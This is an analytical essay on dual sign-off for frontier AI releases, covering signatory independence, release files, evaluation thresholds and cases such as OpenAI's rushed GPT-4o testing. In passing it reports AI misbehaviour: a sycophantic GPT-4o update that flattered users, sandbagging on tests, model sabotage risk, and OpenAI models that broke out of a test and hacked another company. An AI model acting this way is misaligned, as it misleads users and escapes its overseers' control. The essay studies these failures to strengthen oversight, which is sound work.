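Engineers should compare each update with the last version that both signatories approved. If a rise of more than 5 points on a hacking test requires both signatures, four updates that each add 3 points would all pass as minor when compared only with the update before, although the model would have gained 12 points. The second update would already exceed the limit if engineers compared it with the approved version, because the total rise would be 6 points. Anthropic's October 2024 policy guarded against such drift by requiring a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, even if no single improvement was large.

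### Who settles doubtful cases

No table will cover every case. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision in ambiguous cases to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff panel that can only make recommendations about the release itself. At Anthropic, the RSO makes judgement calls on how the policy applies. Both companies are right to put this decision on the safety side, because a product team that can classify its own launch as minor can avoid needing the safety signature.

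OpenAI's arrangement has a weakness, however, because leaders can act without the group. The framework doesn't specify whether they can also decide questions of scope this way. If they can, the chief executive could still decide a case like GPT-4 Turbo alone.

A better rule is that the safety signatory, or a deputy she names, decides doubtful cases in writing within a fixed time, perhaps two working days. The change waits until she answers. The product side can ask her to reconsider but can't substitute an opinion from another department. Her answer should include the reason, such as "same weights, same tools, no change in refusal rates", so that teams with similar changes can see whether it applies to them.

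She also needs to check the cases that nobody thought were doubtful. If product teams log 200 minor changes in a quarter, someone in the safety function could pick 20 at random and sort them again. If 2 of the 20 should have had both signatures, the full list probably contains about 20 such changes, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. That would be a good reason to rewrite the table or to take the sorting away from the teams that keep getting it wrong.

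### The cost of a wide scope

Sending every change to both signatories can leave them too little time to review each one carefully. If a careful review takes three days, one person can do about 75 in a working year. If a company sends her 300 changes, she will have less than a day for each, and corrections to the chatbot's greeting will take up time she needs for the new frontier model. She may well start signing by habit, as the Sydney nurses did.

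Anthropic's first policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods. Anthropic was judging its own rule and benefited from relaxing it, but the explanation is plausible, because a team that spends all its time running existing tests can't develop new ones.

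Companies can reduce the work of dual sign-off without requiring it for fewer models or changes. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those from earlier deployments. Signatories can likewise focus on what has changed since their last approval, as long as someone has confirmed that everything else is the same.

Urgent fixes need separate treatment. If attackers find a way round a classifier, the company shouldn't wait for two signatures before blocking the attack. Any engineer on duty should be able to switch off a feature or return to an approved version, and tell the signatories afterwards. A fix that adds new behaviour is riskier, because a hurried prompt change can cause another incident. One member of the safety function could approve such a fix for 48 hours, after which it must be removed unless it has both signatures.

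Dual sign-off should apply most broadly where a mistake would be hard to undo. If the safety signatory has time to review only one of a new system prompt and a release of weights, she should review the weights, because their release is harder to undo.

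## Making the safety signatory independent

Careful sorting brings the dangerous changes to the safety signatory, but she still has to be willing to refuse them. That depends partly on what would happen to her if she refused. The company largely controls this, because it sets her pay, picks her boss and decides how long she keeps the job.

### What a week's delay is worth

Suppose a company could delay a launch by a week to fix a flaw that might otherwise cause $2 billion in harm, and the delay would cost $20 million in lost sales. If the probability of the harm is p, the delay prevents an expected loss of p × $2 billion, which is more than $20 million whenever p is above 1%.

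The company would not pay for all the harm itself. Suppose lawsuits, fines and lost customers would cost it $500 million, a quarter of the total, and the rest would fall on the victims. A signatory who considers only the company's losses compares the $20 million cost of waiting with p × $500 million, so she delays only when p is above 4%. At 3% she would approve the launch, although the expected harm to everyone is $60 million, three times the cost of waiting.

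A signatory who gets the blame for incidents but bears none of the cost of delay makes the opposite mistake of treating any risk as a reason to wait. She would accept a delay that costs the company $20 million to avoid a 0.1% chance of an incident, even though the expected harm is $2 million. No frontier model is free of risk, so she would hold almost every release.

In general, a signatory who follows her own interests delays when p is above:

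(her share of the delay cost × the delay cost) ÷ (her share of the harm × the harm)

A signatory who bears 5% of both the loss from delaying a model and the harm from releasing it will delay when the risk of harm exceeds 1%, just as she would if she bore all of both. If the two shares differ, her threshold will be too high or too low. A company can't make an employee bear a fixed share of the harm to strangers, but it can stop rewarding her for launches, assess her on unnecessary delays as well as missed dangers, and give her a written limit on acceptable risk.

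### What banks learned about risk officers

Banks offer the best data on independent risk functions. Many had appointed a chief risk officer before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and some of these officers had much more power than others.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk function. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among its five best paid, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. A more experienced and active board risk committee also raised the score. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk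 of extreme losses in the next.

Much of that score measures the risk officer's rank and pay, so it provides little evidence about whom the officer should report to. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied reporting lines directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). US banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. However, the study covers a single crisis and measures how shareholders fared, not how much the banks harmed others.

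Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large US banks over the same years as Ellul and Yerramilli, but their findings in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) were less reassuring. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives. One explanation the researchers give is that traders policed themselves less once somebody else was in charge of risk. Sagan feared similar overcompensation at nuclear sites. The two studies can both be right, because a bank can hold risky derivatives without losing money on them. A bank may gain little from creating the post and more from giving its holder rank and power.

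#### Do cautious firms choose independence?

All three studies compare banks that chose their own arrangements. A cautious bank may appoint a strong risk officer because it is cautious, and would have done well in the crisis anyway. *This Time Is the Same* (2012), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 crisis also tended to do badly a decade later, so some banks seem to have a lasting tendency to take risks. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced the problem by using the previous year's score, but a bank that is growing more cautious might still strengthen its risk function first and cut its risks afterwards.

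Tobias Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015) offers stronger evidence of cause and effect, using about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Loan officers could approve safer applications alone, but they also needed a risk manager's approval if the applicant's rating was worse than a cutoff. Applicants just on either side of the cutoff were almost identical, so any sharp difference in loan outcomes probably came from the second approval. The second approval requirement cut the default rate by more than half.

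At Berg's bank, a salesperson and a risk specialist both had to agree, which is very close to dual sign-off. This is the strongest evidence here that the arrangement can work. But the bank's risk managers had seen how thousands of mortgages turned out, whereas an AI safety signatory might see five launches a year and never learn which of her holds were needed. The default rate also leaves out the good borrowers whom the risk managers turned away.

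*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the results don't show how much each one contributed. A company that wants the whole effect should probably copy all three.

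### Turning independence into rules

The table lists choices for an AI developer based on these findings. The evidence on reporting lines and on who pays is fairly good, but the length of the term is mostly a matter of judgement.

| Choice | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The chief executive picks the signatory | Independent directors pick her, after hearing the chief executive's view |
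| Dismissal | The chief executive can move or dismiss her | Independent directors must agree first, with reasons in writing |
| Reporting line | Head of product or research | The board's safety committee, and the chief executive for daily matters |
| Term | One year, renewable by management | One term of about five years |
| Budget | The product side pays for each review | The board sets a yearly budget, including computing power |
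| Bonus | Depends on launches or revenue | None, or one the board bases on the quality of reviews |
| Shares | A large holding that rises with the company's price | Cash instead of shares, or shares a trustee sells early |
| Route to the board | She may ask for a meeting | She meets directors without management every quarter |

Bank regulators already require or recommend much of this. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommends in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that the board or its risk committee approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. It also recommends that a bank announce a dismissal publicly and explain it to the regulator. An AI developer may have no such regulator, but it could commit to a public announcement. A chief executive who has to explain publicly why the safety signatory is leaving will be more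 reluctant to force her out.

The US Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. For a safety signatory, this seems better than reporting to the board alone, because directors may meet only a few times a year and can't keep the signatory informed of recent changes to the launch plan.

Regular meetings with directors matter because requesting a special one looks like an accusation. If the signatory meets the safety committee every quarter, the chief executive can't infer from a meeting that something is wrong. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers another reason to create a route to directors. It requires an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on catastrophic risks, and the company must pass their reports to its directors at least quarterly.

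The budget row includes computing power because a safety team without it can't run its own tests. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of future AI systems a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for much smaller amounts.

#### OpenAI's one-year advisers

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The stated reasons are continuity and "fresh and timely perspectives". Short terms bring in people who know the latest models and make it easy to replace a member who performs poorly.

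Annual terms also mean that every adviser is less than a year from needing the approval of the people whose launches they review. A member who objects to a big release in March may be out of the group by the following January without being dismissed. Leadership appoints the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one, so it could change the group's advice by replacing the chair. The advisers only make recommendations, but one who wants to be reappointed may soften a recommendation before the chief executive reads it.

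The framework adds to the pressure because the group is supposed to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible advice against needless holds, but the product side already has a strong incentive to point out the disruption, and the advisers' job is to describe the danger.

A longer term that leadership cannot renew would work better. The US Comptroller General, who audits federal spending for Congress, serves a single 15-year term and cannot be reappointed. Fifteen years is far too long in AI, where knowledge dates quickly, but four or five might be enough. The company should also stop the signatory from moving straight into a product job afterwards, because a signatory who hopes to get one still has a reason to please the product leaders.

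### Bonuses and shares

Even a modest bonus can change a signatory's decision. Suppose she gets $200,000 if the company meets its launch targets, and expects to lose $1 million in future earnings if she approves a model that causes a disaster. If she cared only about money, she would hold a launch only when the chance of disaster was above 20%, far above the 1% in the earlier example. Most people care about more than money, but there is no good reason to tie a safety signatory's pay to launch targets.

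European Union law requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff for meeting the goals of their own function, regardless of how the business they oversee performs. For an AI safety signatory, those goals could include finishing reviews on time, finding flaws the company planted in practice files, and giving reasons that hold up when reread a year later. Basing the signatory's bonus on the number of launches stopped would be as bad as basing it on the number approved.

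Shares are harder to deal with, since AI developers use them to pay nearly everyone. A shareholder bears the same fraction of the company's losses from delay and from harm, so the fraction cancels out of the formula. In the example above, someone with 100 shares and someone with 100 million would both prefer to delay only if the risk is above 4%. Shares give their owner a financial reason to judge risk as the company would, ignoring the three-quarters of the harm that falls on other people. The larger the holding, the stronger that reason is relative to conscience, reputation and the written standard.

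#### A co-founder as Anthropic's safety signatory

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve releases together with the chief executive. The company's policy does not name the officer, but Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan in October 2024 and has apparently not announced a successor. Kaplan is one of the company's seven co-founders and its chief science officer. He took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who was then chief technology officer.

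Kaplan holds 242,351,170 Anthropic shares, counting some options and stock awards, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This stake is about 1.4% of the company and was worth about $14.3 billion at the price investors paid in the spring of 2026, before its stock market listing. If a week's delay cost Anthropic $20 million, Kaplan's portion would be $280,000, which would probably matter little to someone with his wealth. But if a long hold lowered the share price by 1%, he would lose about $143 million.

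Kaplan's position also has advantages. The chief executive can't easily pressure a billionaire co-founder with a poor performance review, and a chief scientist can understand the capability tests without relying on someone else's summary. Lichtenberg reports that the co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. This weakens the personal motive but doesn't remove it, since a higher share price would still give them more to donate.

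The larger problem is that the safety signatory is also the chief science officer, who helps to build the models, so he may have to approve research that he directed. The Basel Committee advises banks against this kind of double role and says the chief risk officer should have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue. Anthropic is also much stricter with external reviewers of its Risk Reports, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

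Anthropic could leave Kaplan in charge of research and give the RSO's signature to someone with no shares and no research team. That person would know less and have less influence with the chief executive, at least at first. An easier first step might be a deputy who could refuse sign-off on her own, because Kaplan could still advise her.

### What a stock listing changes

Before a company goes public, its staff can usually sell shares only on occasions the company arranges. Afterwards, the shares trade every weekday, and a safety signatory who owns some can see the same day how much money a hold has cost her. She may also know about a hold before it is announced, and insider trading law forbids trading on that kind of information. Many executives handle this by scheduling their sales months in advance, but she would still have a reason to prefer that bad news come out after a scheduled sale.

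Companies that go public must warn investors about risks, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's warnings included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The same gap separates 1% from 4% in the example, and it means that a release can be a good bet for shareholders but a bad one for the public.

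A stock market listing can also strengthen the safety signatory's position. A company that misleads investors about its safety checks may be breaking securities law, and US law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A signatory who refuses to sign can therefore point out that a false statement about testing could lead to legal action.

Control of the company matters more to the signatory's independence than the share price. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the co-founders, including Kaplan, has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The chief executive sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president,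 chairs it.

The trustees are an obvious choice to appoint and dismiss the RSO, though they could leave this to the directors they elect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a good governance body than one built for AI safety. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need the independent pay committee required of other listed companies, but it should have one for the RSO's pay.

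Anthropic paused releases of new models in November 2026, although Amodei had about as large a stake as Kaplan. This counts against the fear that shareholders always want to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The pause is evidence that he was willing, but an independent signatory is meant for occasions when the chief executive isn't.

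### Safety staff who left or lost their jobs

People decide whether to object partly by looking at what happened to the last person who objected. Few public cases involve a dispute over a particular release, and in each, the company and the employee give different accounts.

The closest case is Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's former vice-president for product policy, who led work on the rules for how people may use its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her in January, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow sexual content. OpenAI cited a complaint that she had discriminated against a male colleague, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation absolutely false. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her colleagues probably can't either. If independent directors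 had to examine such a dismissal before it took effect, staff would at least know that someone without a stake in the launch had looked at the evidence.

A safety signatory needs a written right to contact directors, so that no manager can treat doing so as misconduct. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI is relevant, although it was about security in general and not a launch. OpenAI dismissed him from its safety research staff in April 2024 for leaking information. He said the document was harmless and that the company had earlier given him a warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

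Jan Leike jointly led the OpenAI team that was supposed to get a fifth of the company's computing power. He resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike left days after OpenAI announced a major model, GPT-4o, but he described a long disagreement about priorities, not a dispute over that release.

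OpenAI's former exit agreements show how a company can use shares to silence people after they leave. Staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later spoke out about Microsoft's test in India, refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million. When journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares, though the threat alone may have kept people quiet. Anthropic now promises that no agreement with its staff will stop them from raising safety concerns in public, and it has published a separate anti-retaliation policy.

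Some resignations have little to do with release decisions. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post that is very critical of Anthropic, Jacob Coxon left the company in September 2026, warning that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Trent mentions no dispute over a launch. The number of safety staff who leave is therefore a poor measure of whether a company overrules them.

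### The case for staying close to the engineers

A safety function that is more separate from engineering may know less about the model. Engineers discuss a model's odd behaviour over lunch, in code reviews and in chat channels that the safety staff may not read. A signatory who works on another floor and reports to the board may not hear of a new training method until the finished model arrives, ten days before its launch date.

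Product teams may also tell an independent reviewer less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, makes this argument about company boards. In its mathematical model, a chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also gives the directors grounds to interfere. The executive tells tougher directors less, so a friendlier board can serve shareholders better.

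Real companies seem to behave somewhat like this. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas found in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) that performance then improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and got worse at companies where this was difficult. Because the rules imposed the change, it is hard to attribute the result to cautious firms choosing independence. Frontier AI is surely difficult for outsiders to learn about, so the finding is a serious objection to a safety signatory who has no contact with the engineers.

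As an invented example, suppose a safety reviewer who works beside the engineers finds 85 of every 100 serious flaws but gives way to her colleagues on 17 of them, so she stops 68. A fully independent reviewer who works at a distance from the engineers never gives way but finds only 60, so she stops fewer. If the nearby reviewer instead reports her findings to an independent signatory, and withholds only 5 of the 85, the two of them stop 80.

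The company should keep the release decision independent of the engineers while letting the safety staff who gather information work closely with them. Safety staff can sit with the training team from the first planning meeting, while the safety function hires and pays them and decides on their promotions. They should have access to the team's code, test results and chat channels without having to ask, because a product team under pressure can be slow to answer requests. Moving them to a different team every year or two would make them less likely to go easy on friends, though some knowledge would be lost.

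The signatory should hear about a model early but be careful about helping to design it. If she spends six months choosing the safeguards, she will be judging her own work when she decides whether they are good enough. NASA's rules allow a similar arrangement for its engineering authorities, and it looks no safer in AI. She can tell the team in January what evidence she will want in June and leave the design to the embedded staff.

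## Evidence, criteria and time before signing

A signatory who is free to refuse a launch still has to know when she should. If the product side gives her five slides on Wednesday for a launch on Thursday, her protected job and fixed salary won't help her find out what is wrong with the model.

### What belongs in the file

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for two documents that are a good starting point. The Capabilities Report gives the results of the automated tests run on every covered model before release, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each one with safeguards, presents evidence that they work and estimates the residual risk. It should also point out notable limitations in its information. OpenAI expects staff to choose a metric and a required level for each safeguard, although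 the framework gives no figures.

Anthropic's Risk Reports also record where the company's practice has departed from what the previous report described. Suppose the company promised in March that staff would review every flagged biology conversation within an hour, but by June each review took a day. The signatories should know that before they accept a similar promise.

A release file should also include objections in the critics' own words, as with Anthropic's staff comments and OpenAI's dissent reports. If the safety report's author summarises the objections, they will tend to sound like problems the author has already solved.

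The file also has to list what the testers didn't do. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had noted the omissions in its internal report and thought the risk was low. Without such a note, a signatory may see a score of 20% and not know that a patient attacker could get the model to succeed half the time.

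Testers sometimes rely on results from a different model. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models, because extra training can bring out dangerous abilities. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, the safety report for a newer model, o3-mini, mentioned one such result for GPT-4o and none for anything more recent. A signatory needs to know which results come from the model she is approving, even though testing only older models may have been a sensible use of limited time.

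A model that recognises a test may also deliberately do worse on it, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a test method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a higher score than the model achieved.

#### Is it the same model?

Neither company's published list of contents includes proof that the tested model is the one about to be released. Former OpenAI staff complained to the Financial Times about testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions that engineers keep developing. Outsource Accelerator quotes one who called it "bad practice" to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Engineers can check that claim by rerunning some of the tests on the final version, so the signatory shouldn't have to accept it without evidence.

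The test team can record a hash of the model's weights, along with the versions of the system prompt, classifiers and tools. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. Engineers can then set up the deployment system to block anything that doesn't match these records.

Capability tests are a partial exception. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The file should explain how that version relates to the one customers will get. Safeguard tests have to use the exact system that will go live.

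| Part of the file | What it should contain | When to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Scores next to the limits agreed beforehand | The testers gave the model less time or fewer tools than an attacker would |
| Safeguard tests | How often attacks succeeded, how hard the attackers tried and in which languages | Only the people who built the safeguards attacked them |
| Known gaps | Tests that staff skipped, cut short or ran on another model | The list is empty |
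| Residual risk | Who could still do what harm, and how likely it is | The whole estimate is "low" |
| Dissenting views | Objections in the critics' words, with replies | Nobody had time to comment |
| Version record | Hashes and version numbers of everything going live | Something has changed since the tests |

### Choosing the standard before the results

Suppose a company requires its strongest safeguards for any model that scores above 40% on a hacking test, and a new model scores 43%. One engineer points out that three of the tasks had faulty scoring, and another thinks two more were unrealistically easy. Both may be right, but nobody would have looked for faulty tasks if the model had scored 37%.

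If staff can choose the scoring method after the evaluation, they will probably find one that clears the model. Suppose five reasonable methods each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would clear it would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In practice their errors would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 10%.

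OpenAI sets some of its limits in advance as "indicative thresholds", which are automated test scores that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. The Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so a high score is a strong warning but is not conclusive.

Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests in October 2024. It argued that they could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. These are real problems, but judging each case afresh has a drawback too. In February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it said that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for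 every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Companies can mostly avoid outdated criteria by agreeing on the tests and limits for each release shortly before final testing begins. If a test later turns out to be broken, both signatories should approve the correction, and the file should show the result with and without the correction.

They also need to decide in advance what happens if the results are unclear. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did so with Astra in August 2026. After a few days of results, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying the release. On 1 September, after further tests,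 the company said it believed Astra met the threshold. Waiting until then to act would have left it 25 fewer days to prepare safeguards.

Setting a threshold in advance does little good unless someone promptly checks whether a model has crossed it. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company. Experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) said those models might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. eWeek reported that by 18 August the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

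#### Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. It applied them as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security part of that standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of model weights.

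Under the earlier version of the policy, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very capable employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The revised version extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It counted insiders as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process the weights, or could request it, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop such employees from stealing the model.

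Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any topic) was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

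Its argument about automated research seems sound. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone a copy without safeguards. Anthropic may still have been right that a jailbreak was more likely than theft. But changing which attackers a company must be able to stop is significant, even if the change appears in a footnote.

Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and there is no public evidence that it would have failed the older standard. But because the change came as a launch approached, an outsider can't tell whether the company had thought harder about theft or had found the older standard difficult to meet. Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt by saying whether its security on 22 May also met the older standard.

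A dual sign-off process could avoid the question by applying any relaxed standard only to models whose final testing has not begun. Exceptions should need the board's approval, because the safety signatory will be under the same deadline as everyone else.

### How much testing a rare fault takes

If once in every 10,000 conversations a model encourages someone to stop taking a medicine they need, the chance of seeing this at least once in n test conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

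| Test conversations | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

If a team tests a model in 5,000 conversations and never sees a particular fault, it can be 95% confident only that the fault occurs in fewer than about one in 1,670 conversations. In April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would occur 50,000 times a week.

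Computers can produce 30,000 conversations quickly, but someone has to recognise the fault. At three minutes each, reading them would take 1,500 hours, or four weeks for a team of ten. An automated grader is much faster, but if it recognises only half of the faults, the team needs about 60,000 conversations for the same 95% chance.

Testers can find a fault much more easily when they know where to look. If it appears once in every 500 conversations about medication, about 1,500 of those conversations are enough. But testers can't target a fault they haven't thought of, and test conversations written by staff may differ from real ones. A longer review gives people time to notice something odd and write tests for it.

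### GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One person complained to the Post that this was "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

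Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. An anonymous member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but the schedule was tight. The team had practised for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

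An OpenAI spokesperson said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The preparedness team member said they had agreed among themselves, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

Many employees expected the model to pass, and nothing in the Post's account suggests that the tests missed a catastrophic risk. The complaint was that the launch was planned before the tests were finished. Once a company has chosen the date and sent the invitations, a worrying result on the fifth day of testing becomes a problem for everyone who planned around the launch.

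OpenAI's preparations did include one very good idea, a fallback version. In April, the preparedness team had agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A safety signatory can refuse much more easily if refusing means shipping an earlier version instead of cancelling the event.

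### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company came to approve the update.

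The engineers had combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on standard sets of questions about maths, coding, general chat and personality, with generally good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the release tests measured it.

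OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. The company had to choose between these impressions and the good quantitative results, and it decided to launch the model.

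OpenAI described that as "the wrong call". By Sunday, after two days of watching how people used the update, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Writing on the day OpenAI published its review, the blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the human testers (Willison, 2025). The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the model had been trained on thumbs-up ratings to produce answers users liked. Neither the ratings nor the test will catch a fault that pleases users, so this is a clear case of correlated misses.

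The testers were right this time, but OpenAI's review doesn't mention how often they had felt uneasy about models that turned out fine. If they feel that way about half of all launches, letting any unease block a release would stop far too many. A better rule would delay a release briefly after a vague warning. The testers could spend two days collecting the conversations that bothered them, and colleagues could write a quick test for whatever those had in common. In this case, that might have been enough to identify the flattery before launch.

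#### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches on human judgement even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had barely announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but said that in future it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

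These sensible changes give testers' impressions a formal place in the decision. But OpenAI's review doesn't identify who made the April decision or who would approve behaviour afterwards. It is easier to keep a promise to take qualitative warnings seriously if a named person has to write down why they are overruling one.

### Faster releases and a minimum review time

By April 2025, OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI attributed part of the difference to more efficient, automated tests. Its Preparedness Framework, updated the same month, also presents automation as a response to more frequent releases, with occasional expert "deep dives" to check the automated results.

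Automation saves time and doesn't necessarily reduce quality. A model may take an hour to grade a set of 2,000 biology questions that took people a week. But a laboratory study of whether novices can follow a model's instructions still takes weeks, and so does waiting for outside attackers to find a jailbreak. If every release gets only the tests that fit into five days, the company will know much less about the risks that take longer to measure.

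In the second half of 2026, safety work began to delay some of the most capable models. OpenAI delayed Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that Astra's early results and the July hack had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. Anthropic paused new frontier releases in November. These delays followed alarming results or inadequate safeguards, so they do not guarantee enough time to examine a model that looks fine, as GPT-4o did.

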